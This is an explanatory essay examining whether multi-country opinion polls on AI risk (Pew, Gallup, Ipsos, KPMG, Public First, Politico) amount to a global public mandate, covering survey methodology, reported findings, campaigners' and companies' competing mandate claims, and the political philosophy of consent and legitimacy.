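# Cross-National Opinion Polls on AI Risk as Evidence of a Global Public Mandate

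## What a multi-country poll measures and what a mandate would be

A multi-country poll on artificial intelligence (AI) asks separate samples of people in several countries the same questions. Pollsters ask whether AI worries or excites people, what they expect it to do to jobs, how fast it should advance and whom they trust to regulate it. Campaigners, companies and officials cite the answers, and some present them as a mandate, meaning that the public has given a particular actor the authority to take a particular course.

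Two 37-country surveys published in September 2026 gave different impressions of public opinion on AI. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) presented Pew Research Center's survey on September 17, and *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) presented Gallup's five days later. In 34 of Gallup's countries, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). The two organizations asked different questions, so both headlines can be true. But if a government ordered AI companies to slow down because of the first, and a company sped up because of the second, each could claim to be doing what the world wants. Whether the polls would give either of them any authority to do so depends on how pollsters arrive at their numbers and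 on what a mandate is.

### How pollsters make a multi-country poll

Pew writes its questionnaires in English, and local agencies then translate them. In 2019 that meant more than 45 languages for 34 countries, according to Pew Research Center's *Questionnaire Design and Translation*. The older way to check a translation was to have a second translator put it back into English and compare the two English versions, but this misses many problems because a competent translator can turn a clumsy translation into smooth English. Pew Research Center's *How we translate survey questions to be fielded around the world* (2022) describes the method that many researchers now prefer, in which translators and reviewers argue over the wording until they agree, and then test it. In an Indian survey, the first Hindi translation of "Do your children ever read scripture?" used a word for Hindu scriptures only,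 although interviewers would also ask Muslims and Christians the question. A reviewer caught the mistake. Words like "concerned" and "regulate" carry the same risk in questions about AI.

Next the pollster draws a sample. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Across much of Latin America, Africa and Asia, this means sending interviewers to people's homes. Pew Research Center's *Survey Mode and Sample Design* describes the steps. The pollster randomly selects large districts, then smaller areas within them, down to a city block or a village. There the interviewer visits randomly chosen addresses from a register or, if no register exists, walks a route and stops at a fixed interval, such as every fifth home. The interviewer uses a random method to pick one adult in the household and usually tries up to three times to interview that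 person. Elsewhere interviewers call random telephone numbers. Gallup's World Poll, a regular survey that has reached more than 160 countries, uses the telephone where phones reach at least 80% of the population or where telephone polling is customary.

A single poll can mix several survey methods. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) used telephone interviews in 13 countries, face-to-face interviews in 10, and mostly online responses in Australia and the United States. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022) warns that many people answer certain questions differently to an interviewer than in private on a screen. The effect is strongest for embarrassing subjects, which AI mostly is not, but different survey methods may still explain part of a gap between two countries.

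Many pollsters instead use an online panel of people who have signed up to answer surveys. They usually fill quotas from the panel, such as a set number of women or of people under 30, until the sample resembles the country. This is quick and cheap. However, nobody knows what chance each person had of being included, and people without internet access had none, as OPRE (2024), a research office of the United States government, points out. Pew does not use such panels abroad, because it doubts that they are representative and sees no established way to gauge their accuracy across countries. Langer (2026), citing several comparative studies, told AAPOR's annual conference that volunteer samples describe a population less accurately than probability samples do. Langer's firm sells the more expensive probability polling, so the claim should be checked against those studies rather than dismissed.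 The problem is how panel members are recruited rather than the online interviewing. Pew's American panel also answers mostly online, but Pew recruits its members by writing to randomly selected home addresses.

Coverage, the share of a population that a survey's method can reach, is incomplete even in careful surveys. Pew's international samples include only adults 18 and over who live outside institutions (Pew Research Center, *International Surveys*). Gallup's World Poll starts at age 15 and excludes areas where interviewers would be in danger.

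Pollsters then weight the answers so that those from underrepresented groups count for more. If women make up 40% of a sample and half of the country, each woman's answer counts 1.25 times and each man's about 0.83 times. Weighting can correct only the imbalances the pollster knows about. It also works only if the women who answered think like the women who did not.

### What the margin of error leaves out

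National samples in these polls usually have at least 1,000 people. AAPOR (2016) gives the standard margin of error for a sample of that size:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.031, or ±3.1 percentage points

The two 0.5s stand for a result of 50%, where random sampling error is largest. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, meaning that if a pollster drew many random samples of 1,000 people, about 95 in 100 would give a result within 3.1 points of the true figure. Uneven weights and clustered interviews widen the margin. Gallup (2024) accounts for this by multiplying the margin by the square root of a "design effect". For a Czech sample of 1,001 people with a design effect of 1.35, the margin was 3.6 points.

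A poll's margin of error accounts only for chance in who is sampled. Suppose 60% of a country's adults are online, and 55% of them want AI to advance more slowly, compared with 40% of the other 40% of adults. The true national figure is 0.6 × 55 + 0.4 × 40 = 49%, just short of a majority. A pollster who samples 1,000 online adults at random can expect to find about 55%, with a margin of ±3.1 points, and will report a majority that does not exist. Interviewing 10,000 people would shrink the margin to ±1 point but leave the result just as wrong. Weighting by age and education would help only to the extent that offline people hold the same views as online people of the same age and schooling.

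Refusals cause a similar problem. For *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally*, Pew Research Center surveyed 3,507 members of its American panel in March 2026, with a margin of error of ±1.9 points. The response rate was 3% after counting everyone who had declined or dropped out since the first invitation. Pew weights its data to correct for this, but the margin of error does not measure how well the correction worked. *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls* proposes a "total margin of error" that would include the possible effect of nonresponse, and recommends that poll reports routinely include it.

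Election results give some idea of how much error a poll's theoretical margin leaves out, because the polls can be checked against the count. Morris's *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* compared 10,443 American election polls with the certified results and found that about 23% missed by more than their theoretical margin, rather than the 5% expected from chance alone. Election pollsters also have to guess who will vote, so the figure does not apply directly to polls about AI. No count exists of how worried a country is about AI, so a pollster who gets it wrong may never find out.

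The formula is even less justified for an online panel, because the respondents were not randomly selected. Since 2015, AAPOR has allowed pollsters to report a measure of precision for such samples if they describe the statistical model behind it and how they validated its assumptions.

Finally, someone has to combine dozens of national results into one number. Pew uses the cross-country median, which is the middle value when countries are ranked by result, so each country counts equally regardless of population. In 2025 the median share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI was 34% across 25 countries, which was the result for the Netherlands, in thirteenth place. India's share was 19%. If it had doubled, well over a hundred million more people would have been more concerned than excited, but the median would have risen by only one point. The median describes the middle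 country and does not estimate the share of humanity that is worried. Pollsters did not design these surveys to estimate that share. The *AAPOR WAPOR Task Force Report on Quality in Comparative Surveys* defines a comparative survey as one that studies several populations in order to compare them.

### What a mandate would need

Any claim to a mandate has to establish four things: who gives it, who receives it, what it permits, and the act that gives it. In a strike ballot, for example, a union's members authorize their executive to call a strike over this year's pay by voting under rules that everybody knew beforehand. If any of these four things is missing, a large majority does not make up for it. If 90% of the workers at one factory vote to strike, the executive still cannot use that vote to call a strike at a second factory.

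Elections give a less definite mandate. The winning party clearly has the right to hold office, but politicians often dispute whether voters also authorized each item in its program, since each voter had only one vote for the whole program.

Suppose a poll finds that 60% of people in most countries want AI to advance more slowly. The public is presumably the giver of any mandate, though some thousands of people answered for it. The mandate has no receiver, because the question did not specify who should slow AI down. It is also unclear what the answer permits, since a tax, a licensing rule and an outright ban would all slow AI down. And the pollster did not tell people that a reply would count as consent to anything. A pollster can fix some of these problems by naming a government and describing a specific treaty. It is much harder to settle whether any question could turn an answer into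 an authorization, an act by which people give someone the right to decide for them.

A mandate is one route to legitimacy, but arguments about polls easily confuse two kinds of legitimacy. Normative legitimacy is having the right to rule or decide. Sociological legitimacy is being believed to have that right by the people affected, correctly or not. A dictator may have sociological legitimacy after years of propaganda, while an honestly elected president may lack it in half the country after a false story about stolen votes.

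Pollsters can measure sociological legitimacy by asking about it, but they often ask a related question instead. Poushter and colleagues, for example, reported how much people trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. Someone may think a foreign power is capable of regulating AI but has no right to do so for others. Inferring what an actor has a right to do from what people believe also requires a further premise, such as that a government may impose only what the governed accept. That is a claim in political philosophy, which no survey result can establish.

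### Which decisions are at issue

The largest decision is whether to build superintelligence, AI that would surpass humans at nearly all mental tasks. A company in one country could in effect make that decision for everybody, though most of the people affected have no vote in that country. Another decision is whether to pause or slow development, which was under discussion when the September polls came out. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) set Pew's results beside calls for a slowdown from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission.

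Governments could also agree on limits by treaty. They already have procedures for consenting to treaties, so a poll would at most strengthen authority they already have. One state or company might instead act alone in a way that binds everyone else, for example by releasing a system that others wanted withheld or by forcing developers abroad to stop. It would have no procedure for getting consent from the people affected, so its authority would depend far more on a claim to speak for the world's public.

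Both those who want to stop advanced AI development and those who want to continue it bear the burden of showing a public mandate. A poll that fails to authorize a pause does not authorize continued development either. A company that builds advanced AI usually relies on the absence of a law against it, which amounts to legal permission from one state and not a mandate from the public of any other.

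There are three competing views of the polls. The first is that they give a public mandate, at least where large majorities in many countries agree. The second is that no poll, however good, can authorize a decision. The third is that polls show whose authority would be contested, over which decisions, and in which countries. Supporters of these views disagree about who was in the samples, how pollsters worded the questions, what the respondents knew about AI, and whether national majorities add up to one global public.

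## What multi-country polls have found about AI

Most of the figures people cite on international opinion about AI come from seven polls. Most of the questions were about people's feelings and expectations, such as whether AI worries or excites them and what they think it will do to jobs. Only one poll, covering six Western countries, reported how many people wanted AI development to slow down.

### Pew on concern and excitement

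Pew Research Center, a nonprofit organization in Washington, interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January 8 and April 26, 2025, and put its main question to another 5,023 in the United States in June. In the American questionnaire (Pew Research Center, 2026), Pew asks how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel. They can choose more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or an equal mix of the two. Pew varies the order of the first two answers and keeps the mixed answer last.

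*Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that across 25 countries, a median of 34% of adults were mainly concerned about AI, 42% were both concerned and excited, and 16% were mainly excited. The mixed answer was the most common in 15 countries. Excitement was not the most common answer in any country, and no more than three in ten people chose it anywhere. About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were mainly concerned, compared with 16% in South Korea.

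Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026. The News International gives the medians as 37% for mainly concerned and 41% for the mixed answer. The list of countries changed, and the median depends on which countries are in it, so the rise from 34% to 37% does not show that worry grew by three points. Lippert reported growing concern only "in some places". In the United States, where Pew asked the question in June of both years, the share who were mainly concerned went from 50% to 52%. The margin of error is ±1.8 points for the 2026 figure and similar for the 2025 figure, so chance alone could produce that difference.

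АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary of Pew's results, lists the highest levels of concern as 53% in Australia, 52% in the United States and Brazil, and 50% in Canada. The mainly concerned were therefore a slim majority at most, and in most of the 37 countries they were a minority. Pew's results support the claim that the mainly concerned outnumber the mainly excited in most countries, with a large group in between, but not the stronger claim that most people in most countries are mainly worried about AI.

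Respondents were more pessimistic when Pew asked about AI's consequences. On employment, Americans could say that AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference over the next 20 years, or that they were not sure. The share expecting fewer jobs was 76% in Australia and South Korea, 71% in the United States, 68% in Greece, 61% in Canada and Britain, and 60% in France. Nigeria was the only country where more people expected AI to create jobs than to destroy them, but the difference, 27% to 26%, is within the margin of error for a sample of the usual size.

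In all 37 countries, more people expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to narrow it. However, a majority expected the gap to widen only in South Korea (54%) and Australia (52%), and the American figure was 46%. In most countries, 10% or less thought AI would narrow the gap, and the highest figure was 24%, in Pakistan. In every country except South Korea and Australia, at least three in ten people expected little change or had no answer.

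More South Koreans were mainly excited about AI (21%) than mainly concerned, yet no country was more pessimistic about its effects on jobs or inequality. These answers are compatible, since a person can enjoy using AI and still expect other people to lose their jobs because of it. But a ministry that wanted to promote AI and a union that wanted to restrain it could each cite the same respondents.

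### Gallup and Microsoft on positive and negative feelings

Gallup ran its survey with Microsoft, which sells AI products, and published results for 37 of a planned 140 countries in September 2026. The questions were part of its World Poll, which is conducted by telephone or face to face. ABC Color's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026), a news agency report in a Paraguayan newspaper, gave the main result as positive feelings predominating in 92% of the countries, the same 34 out of 37 that Chalfant reported. This is easy to misread as 92% of people. A country also counts equally toward the 92% whether positive feelings lead by two points or by forty.

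Pew's figures look very different when counted this way. АПН names five countries where the mainly excited outnumbered the mainly concerned: Israel (29% mainly excited), Ghana (27%), Nigeria (25%), South Korea (21%) and Bangladesh (10%). Differences between the two sets of countries might explain some of the gap between five and 34, but differences between the questions probably explain more. Pew asked about the increased use of AI in daily life and offered a mixed answer, which about four in ten people chose. Gallup's headline compares positive feelings about AI with negative ones.

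If 10% of respondents in Bangladesh were mainly excited about AI and fewer were mainly concerned, then more than 80% felt both equally or did not answer. Describing Bangladesh as a country where excitement outweighs concern would be accurate, but it would give readers almost no information about most Bangladeshis.

Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reported that Gallup found people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more afraid for the future, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". Many respondents elsewhere had no experience of AI, and on average 57% of respondents had never used it.

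### Ipsos, KPMG and Public First

The AI Monitor, a regular survey by the market research company Ipsos, uses online panels and covered 32 countries in 2026. Many of its questions ask whether people agree with a statement about AI. Ipsos (2026) found that 54% thought products and services using AI had profoundly changed their daily lives in the past three to five years, and 66% expected them to do so in the next three to five. 49% agreed that the potential benefits of AI for society outweigh the environmental costs.

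Ipsos's 54% figure is hard to reconcile with Gallup's finding that 57% of people had never used AI. Differences in the questions may explain some of the gap, since a person might count film recommendations as an AI service but not think of themselves as having "used AI". The two companies also surveyed different numbers of countries. But Ipsos interviewed only members of an online panel, while Gallup also reaches people who are offline, and this probably matters a good deal.

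Ipsos also reported that in 17 of the 28 countries it surveyed in both 2025 and 2026, people had become less likely to think that AI brings more benefits than drawbacks. This is weak evidence of a worldwide turn against AI. If opinion had not changed anywhere and each country's result had drifted up or down at random, 17 or more of the 28 would show a decline about one time in six. A few large declines would be stronger evidence than many tiny ones.

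The survey covering the most countries is also the oldest. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) at the University of Melbourne worked with the consulting firm KPMG to survey more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. They used online panels between November 2024 and January 2025. They asked mainly about trust, and found that 46% of people were willing to trust AI systems, including 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones. They also found that 70% thought AI needed regulation.

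Public First, a London-based consultancy, polled 18,000 people in 15 countries in June 2026, or about 1,200 per country. Press coverage focused on the rivalry between the United States and China. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) reported that most respondents now saw China ahead in AI capability, though not in trust. *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026) reported that more than 90% believed AI would transform the world. This result doesn't show whether respondents thought the transformation would be good, since someone who expects a cure for cancer and someone who expects a catastrophe could both agree.

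Public First also asked whether people thought AI would make society better or worse. Those who said worse outnumbered those who said better by the largest margins in the United States and Canada, according to GZERO Media (2026).

Companies that sell AI, or advice about it, helped produce several of these surveys. Google commissioned another, in which Ipsos (2026) interviewed roughly 21,000 adults online in 21 countries in September and October 2025. Sponsors, including campaign groups, can influence what the public hears without tampering with the answers, because they can help choose the questions and the headline.

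### Catastrophic risk and slowing development

The results so far don't show how likely people think a catastrophe is, or whether they want developers to slow down. People can worry about losing an accounting job to AI without ever having thought about human extinction, or enjoy using a chatbot and still be terrified of superintelligence.

GZERO Media reports that in Public First's June poll, loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common fears, along with job displacement and misuse by bad actors, and that many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". This suggests that the idea has spread well beyond specialists. But people can name a fear without thinking it probable, and naming it doesn't require them to give anything up.

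The most direct evidence comes from a September 2026 poll by Politico and Public First in six Western countries. Depending on the country, 45 to 51% of respondents wanted AI development slowed, while 31 to 40% wanted more powerful models. Between 55 and 65% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

In all six countries, more people wanted AI slowed than wanted more powerful models, since the lowest figure for slowing is higher than the highest figure for more powerful models. A campaigner could truthfully write this, but not that most people want AI slowed. Slowing fell short of a majority in at least one country, and its best result, 51%, is too close to call.

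In every country, at least 55% of people saw a moderate risk or worse, but no more than 51% wanted development slowed, so some people in each country saw the risk and did not ask for a slowdown. They may have thought that a rival country would carry on anyway, or that the benefits were worth the danger. Some may not have connected the two questions. It is also unclear what "moderate" meant to them, since one person might use the word for a 1% chance of extinction and another for a 30% chance.

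The choice of countries is a more basic limit. Even the six most populous Western countries together have only about 8% of the world's people, so a poll of six Western countries cannot show what the other 92% think about slowing AI. People elsewhere generally feel more positive about AI, so they might be less keen to slow it, but the South Korean results suggest that how people feel about AI is an unreliable guide to their other opinions.

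The Melbourne finding that 70% of people want AI regulated does not show that they want a slowdown, though it covers far more countries than the polls on that question. Someone could support a regulation requiring companies to label AI-generated pictures and also want AI to advance as fast as possible.

| Poll | When | Sample | Main result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew 2025 | January to April 2025; June in the US | 33,356 adults in 25 countries; telephone, face to face and online | Medians: 34% mainly concerned, 42% equally concerned and excited, 16% mainly excited | Poushter and colleagues |
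| Pew 2026 | February to June 2026 | Over 50,000 people in 37 countries; telephone, face to face and online | Medians: 37% mainly concerned, 41% equally concerned and excited | The News International |
| Gallup and Microsoft | Published September 2026 | 37 of a planned 140 countries; telephone and face to face | More positive than negative feelings in 34 countries | Chalfant |
| Ipsos AI Monitor | 2026 | 32 countries; online panels | 66% expect AI products to change their daily lives profoundly within three to five years | Ipsos |
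| University of Melbourne and KPMG | November 2024 to January 2025 | Over 48,000 people in 47 countries; online panels | 46% willing to trust AI systems; 70% think regulation necessary | Gillespie and colleagues |
| Public First | June 2026 | 18,000 people in 15 countries | Over 90% think AI will transform the world | Chen |
| Politico and Public First | September 2026 | Six Western countries | 45 to 51% want development slowed; 55 to 65% see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | Politico |

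### Where worry is highest, and among whom

People in rich countries tend to worry more about AI, a pattern that Pew, Gallup, Public First and the Melbourne researchers all found in some form. People in much of Asia and Africa are more hopeful, or at least less worried. Nigeria and Ghana were among the few countries where Pew found more excitement than concern, and Pakistanis were the most likely to think that AI would narrow the gap between rich and poor.

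Income does not fully explain the differences between countries. South Korea and Israel are rich, and both had more people mainly excited than mainly concerned in 2026. Brazil is a middle-income country, and Brazilians were as worried as Americans. Pollsters often find optimism in Latin America, but Brazil, the region's largest country, is an exception.

Moira Fagan, a senior researcher at Pew, has linked the difference to exposure. The News International reports that people in wealthier countries are more likely to have heard or read a lot about AI, and that greater awareness goes with a stronger belief that it will eliminate jobs. Exposure may be the right explanation for views about jobs, but it explains general concern less well, because individuals with more exposure are often less worried. Poushter and colleagues found that in many countries people who were online almost constantly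 were less worried than those who were online less (20% versus 52% in Greece). In about half of the countries, people with less education were also more likely to be mainly concerned.

People in rich, well-connected countries are more worried about AI, but within a country, well-connected people are often less worried. Personal exposure therefore probably doesn't fully explain the difference between countries. The kinds of jobs people have, the tone of the news, and how much people think they stand to lose might also play a part.

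So many people have mixed feelings about AI that the way a writer counts them can determine the impression a poll gives. In June 2026, 52% of Americans were mainly concerned, 37% were equally concerned and excited, and 9% were mainly excited. A campaigner could report that 89% were at least as concerned as excited, while a company could report that 46% were at least as excited as concerned. Both figures are correct because both include the 37% who were equally concerned and excited.

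Age differences depend on the question. On Pew's 2025 question about daily life, older people were more worried than younger people in most countries. In Greece, 59% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35. In many of the countries, older people were also less likely to answer, so the gap was wider among those who did.

The 2026 results suggest that worry is less likely to fade as younger generations replace older ones than the 2025 figures might have implied. Older people were still more concerned overall, but АПН reports that the recent growth in concern came from the young, most noticeably in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia. Young people were already more worried than older people about jobs in several countries, including Canada, France, India and Indonesia. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of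 AI* (2026) reports that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, while the share among people aged 65 and over rose from 58% to 63%.

Women are more worried about AI than men in some countries. In the United Kingdom, 47% of women and 32% of men were mainly concerned in 2025.

### How far the pollsters confirm one another

The contrast between richer and poorer countries is the best-supported finding, because four teams found it using different questions and different ways of reaching people. Two of them, Pew and Gallup, interview people at home in many of the poorer countries, so the contrast probably isn't just a result of online polling, which may attract educated city dwellers who like technology in those countries. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because Pew Research Center notes that Gallup was one of three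 organizations that directed the interviews for Pew's spring 2026 survey, and any weakness in Gallup's fieldwork could affect both.

Fear of job losses also recurs. Pew found it in nearly every country, and Public First found it among the most common worries, although Public First's result does not confirm Pew's percentages.

Other findings depend on a single pollster. Only Pew measured the size of the group with mixed feelings, and its question offered that answer as an option. Pew is also the only source for the age and sex differences above and for the finding that, in every country surveyed, more people expect AI to widen inequality than to narrow it. Pew has asked about concern and excitement twice, though, with similar results. Only Ipsos reported that people in 17 countries had become less convinced of AI's benefits.

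The evidence is thinnest on slowing AI and on extinction, where it comes from one poll in six countries. The other sign that people fear losing control of AI comes from a poll by the same firm. A different pollster could confirm or contradict the Western results by asking the same questions in India, Nigeria and Brazil.

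## The view that polls give a public mandate

### George Gallup's sampling referendum

The idea that a poll can give a public mandate is about as old as modern polling. The pollster George Gallup and the sociologist Saul Rae argued for it in *The Pulse of Democracy* (1940). They took up a problem that the British historian James Bryce had described in 1888. Bryce thought democracy would reach a further stage if people could find out at any time what the majority wanted, without going through representatives and perhaps without voting at all. He saw no practical way to do this in a country as large as the United States, where constant referendums would be slow and expensive. Gallup's solution was to question a few thousand people chosen to resemble the electorate (Doktorov, *George Gallup*, 2011). He called this a "sampling referendum".

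The presidential election of 1936 made sample polling famous. The *Literary Digest*, a magazine that polled millions of people by post, forecast 43% of the vote for Franklin Roosevelt. Gallup forecast 55.7% from a far smaller sample. Roosevelt won 62.5%, so Gallup's forecast was almost seven points too low but predicted the right winner. By 1940, Gallup and Rae reported twelve election forecasts with an average error of 3.5 points. They argued that if samples could predict a vote on candidates, they could also measure opinion on the many issues that elections leave unsettled.

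In Gallup's view, polls would also protect legislators from lobbies. Between elections, legislators hear mostly from party machines and pressure groups, which Gallup described as minorities posing as the majority (Igo 2006, *A Gold Mine and a Tool for Democracy*). A poll could show that a lobby had far less support than it claimed. Gallup also had examples of the public reaching a position before its representatives. Time's *The Black & White Beans* reported in 1948 that, by Gallup's figures, Americans in 1940 had supported the military draft three months before Congress did. Elmo Roper, another early pollster, argued that polls were more democratic than elections because they included people who never voted.

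Splichal, in *Political Institutionalisation of Public Opinion Through Polling*, writes that Gallup treated poll results as a "mandate from the people". According to a friend of Gallup's quoted by Doktorov, though, Gallup thought politicians had a moral obligation to follow the polls but not a constitutional one. Gallup and Rae wrote that polls would only supplement the work of elected representatives. Yudin (2018), in *Theory and Technology of Permanent Referendum*, finds this inconsistent. If a poll is the people ruling directly, it is hard to see why representatives should still make the final decision.

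The position is consistent if it makes a weaker claim, that a poll obliges politicians to respond to public opinion but not to follow it. A mayor who learns that 80% of a town wants a bridge repaired, for example, has a strong reason to repair it and owes the town an explanation if the work doesn't happen. The mayor still has to decide whether the town can afford it, and voters can still remove the mayor for deciding badly.

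Gallup also thought that pollsters should ask people only about things they understood and cared about. His organization later tried to make its questions more like a real referendum. In *Get a Clear Answer*, Morales describes the "Gallup referendum", in which interviewers outline a proposal that lawmakers are considering and ask people whether they are for or against it. This format at least makes clear what a "yes" supports. None of the main results from multi-country polls on AI comes from a question of this kind.

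Gallup's *Americans Want Leaders to Pay Attention to Public Opinion* found that Americans thought the country would be better off if its leaders paid more attention to polls. But most did not believe that a random sample of 1,000 adults could accurately reflect the nation's views.

### Who claims a mandate on AI

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. The questionnaire briefly described "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI and asked about possible benefits as well as risks. The institute's main result, reported in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), is that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable, and 57% thought the same of expert-level AI. On regulation,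 73% wanted slow, heavily regulated development and 12% opposed strong regulation. Only 5% wanted either technology developed as quickly as possible.

The institute concluded that these preferences send "a clear mandate for policymakers and industry leaders" to advance cautiously, educate people and involve trusted scientific institutions. Almost any AI company could say that it already does this. Later that month the institute launched a public statement with a much stronger demand. The statement, whose text appears in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably.

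The institute's president, Max Tegmark, also used the numbers loosely when he said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He apparently counted everyone except the 5% who wanted the technology as quickly as possible. But that group includes the 31% who didn't ask for a prohibition or a delay either, and some of them may have had no opinion.

Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, went further beyond the evidence. He said AI developers had never asked humanity whether this was OK, and added, "We did – and they think it's unacceptable." The only new poll in the announcement was of Americans. They are about 4% of humanity, and they represent the rest especially poorly because, as Pew found, they are among the most worried people in the world about AI. Aguirre's conclusion might still be true, but the poll is weak evidence for it.

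The statement doesn't specify which public has to agree, what question a pollster should ask, or how much support counts as strong public buy-in. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, published by an organization that receives money from the institute, the 64% in the institute's poll consisted of 30% who said superhuman AI should never be developed and 34% who would allow it once it was safe. If scientists agreed it was safe, the 34% would have their condition met, and with the 5% who wanted development at full speed they would make 39% in favor. If the remaining 31% also supported it, the total would reach 70%. The poll therefore leaves open whether the public would support development once scientists agreed it was safe, and a campaigner and a company could each pick a threshold that gave the answer they wanted.

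Google also finds a "clear mandate" in a survey, but a very different one. *From experimental to essential* (2026) presents the company's third annual survey with Ipsos, conducted online in 21 countries, as showing that the world has embraced AI. It reports that 53% of people were more excited about AI's possibilities and 46% more concerned about its risks, and that 58% thought fostering AI innovation in science and medicine was more important than protecting industries through regulation.

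Google sees a mandate "for responsibility and collaboration" in the findings that 74% were confident in technology companies to oversee AI and 69% wanted governments and companies to work together on using AI to improve access to public services. But people can be confident that a company would oversee AI well without having authorized it to do so. And people who want AI to improve access to public services have not said who should control superintelligence.

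Google acknowledges that only 33% of Americans were more excited than concerned about AI. It also argues that familiarity creates optimism, since 69% of AI users were more excited than concerned, compared with 29% of non-users. But people who already like the idea of AI are more likely to try it, which could explain the difference instead.

Opposing sides used competing polls in policy disputes before AI. In 2001, when President George W. Bush was deciding whether to fund research on embryonic stem cells, a diabetes charity advertised a poll showing solid support for funding. The Catholic bishops, who opposed the research, released a survey showing how much the answers depended on the wording. Bowman complained in *Knowing the Public Mind* that such polls had become "weapons in political battles". Bowman thought people would stop trusting polls in general if they came to believe that a poll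 could prove anything. Google and the Future of Life Institute risk the same loss of trust when each describes the answers to its own questions as an instruction from the public.

### The argument for a mandate

The best case for a mandate doesn't depend on any single sponsor's survey. It can be set out in three premises:

1. Large majorities, in repeated polls and in many countries, want governments to hold back the most dangerous kinds of AI until they are safe.
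2. Nobody has better evidence of what the world's people want.
3. Anyone who would expose other people to a serious risk must get their consent first, and must wait until they have it.

The conclusion is that a government that holds back dangerous AI acts with the public's authority, while a company that presses ahead does not.

Large majorities in many countries support some regulation of AI, as the Melbourne survey showed, but the evidence on stopping or slowing development comes from the United States and a few other Western countries. The Future of Life Institute found that 64% of Americans wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. In the Politico and Public First poll, however, only around half supported slowing down. American pollsters have also asked people to choose between a ban and safety standards, rather than between a ban and nothing. The polls could therefore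 provide much stronger support for a government that required safety tests than for one that halted development altogether.

The claim that nobody has better evidence is more convincing. National elections are rarely decided by AI, and they exclude foreigners who would share the risk. Petitions attract people who already agree with them. In Google's survey, 62% of people had used a chatbot, but using one does not imply consent to superintelligence. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) cites more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada who have warned of extinction and called for binding limits. They have at least won elections, but few of their voters can have chosen them for their views on superintelligence. William Albig, an early scholar of public opinion whom Splichal discusses, defended polls on related grounds, arguing that without them politicians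 would still try to guess what the public wanted, but with worse information.

The best evidence available can still be too weak to act on. If the only witness to a robbery saw it from a mile away, a court should not convict on that testimony alone. Having nothing better than polls is a reason to take them seriously and to run more of them, but a survey of 2,000 Americans still doesn't show what the rest of the world thinks.

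The premise about consent matters most because it lowers the standard of evidence that campaigners have to meet. If the people at risk must consent, campaigners only need to show that those people have not agreed. Otherwise, they need a majority for holding AI back, which no poll has found in most of the world. The Politico poll does not meet that standard, but it does suggest that companies lack the public's consent, since support for more powerful models was well below half in every country.

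Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Future of Life Institute's statement, defended it on similar grounds. He said it demanded adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers say could cause human extinction, and was not a ban in the usual sense. The signatories think the people creating the danger should have to ask the public first, which is why they would require public buy-in to lift the prohibition but not to impose it.

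This principle is reasonable, but it is a moral one, so no poll can establish it. People who want faster progress can also use it to argue against a prohibition. If advanced AI would cure a disease ten years sooner, a prohibition exposes people with that disease to a serious risk without their consent. A defender of the principle can reply that failing to rescue someone is different from endangering them, and that extinction, unlike a delay, is irreversible. That reply seems strong for superintelligence but much weaker for a medical AI system that could not plausibly escape anyone's control.

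It is also unclear how many people must consent. If everybody exposed to a risk must agree, one person could veto any new technology, and even 90% support for superintelligence would not permit anyone to build it. If a majority is enough, it would be allowed to endanger the minority without the minority's consent, which the premise was supposed to prevent.

Even if the premise is right, it supports less than a mandate. It implies that a company should not build superintelligence without the consent of the people it would endanger, but not that the public has authorized any particular government to stop a company in another country. The case for a treaty also depends little on polls. Miotti cites no surveys and argues from the danger of superintelligence, the lack of any known way to control it, and every country's interest in survival.

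### The climate precedent

Pollsters have already run larger and more detailed multi-country polls on another global risk, climate change. *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (2024), by Andre and colleagues, reports answers from nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries to questions added to Gallup's World Poll. Of these respondents, 89% thought their national government should do more to fight global warming, and 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to the cause. On average, respondents guessed that only 43% of their compatriots would do the same.

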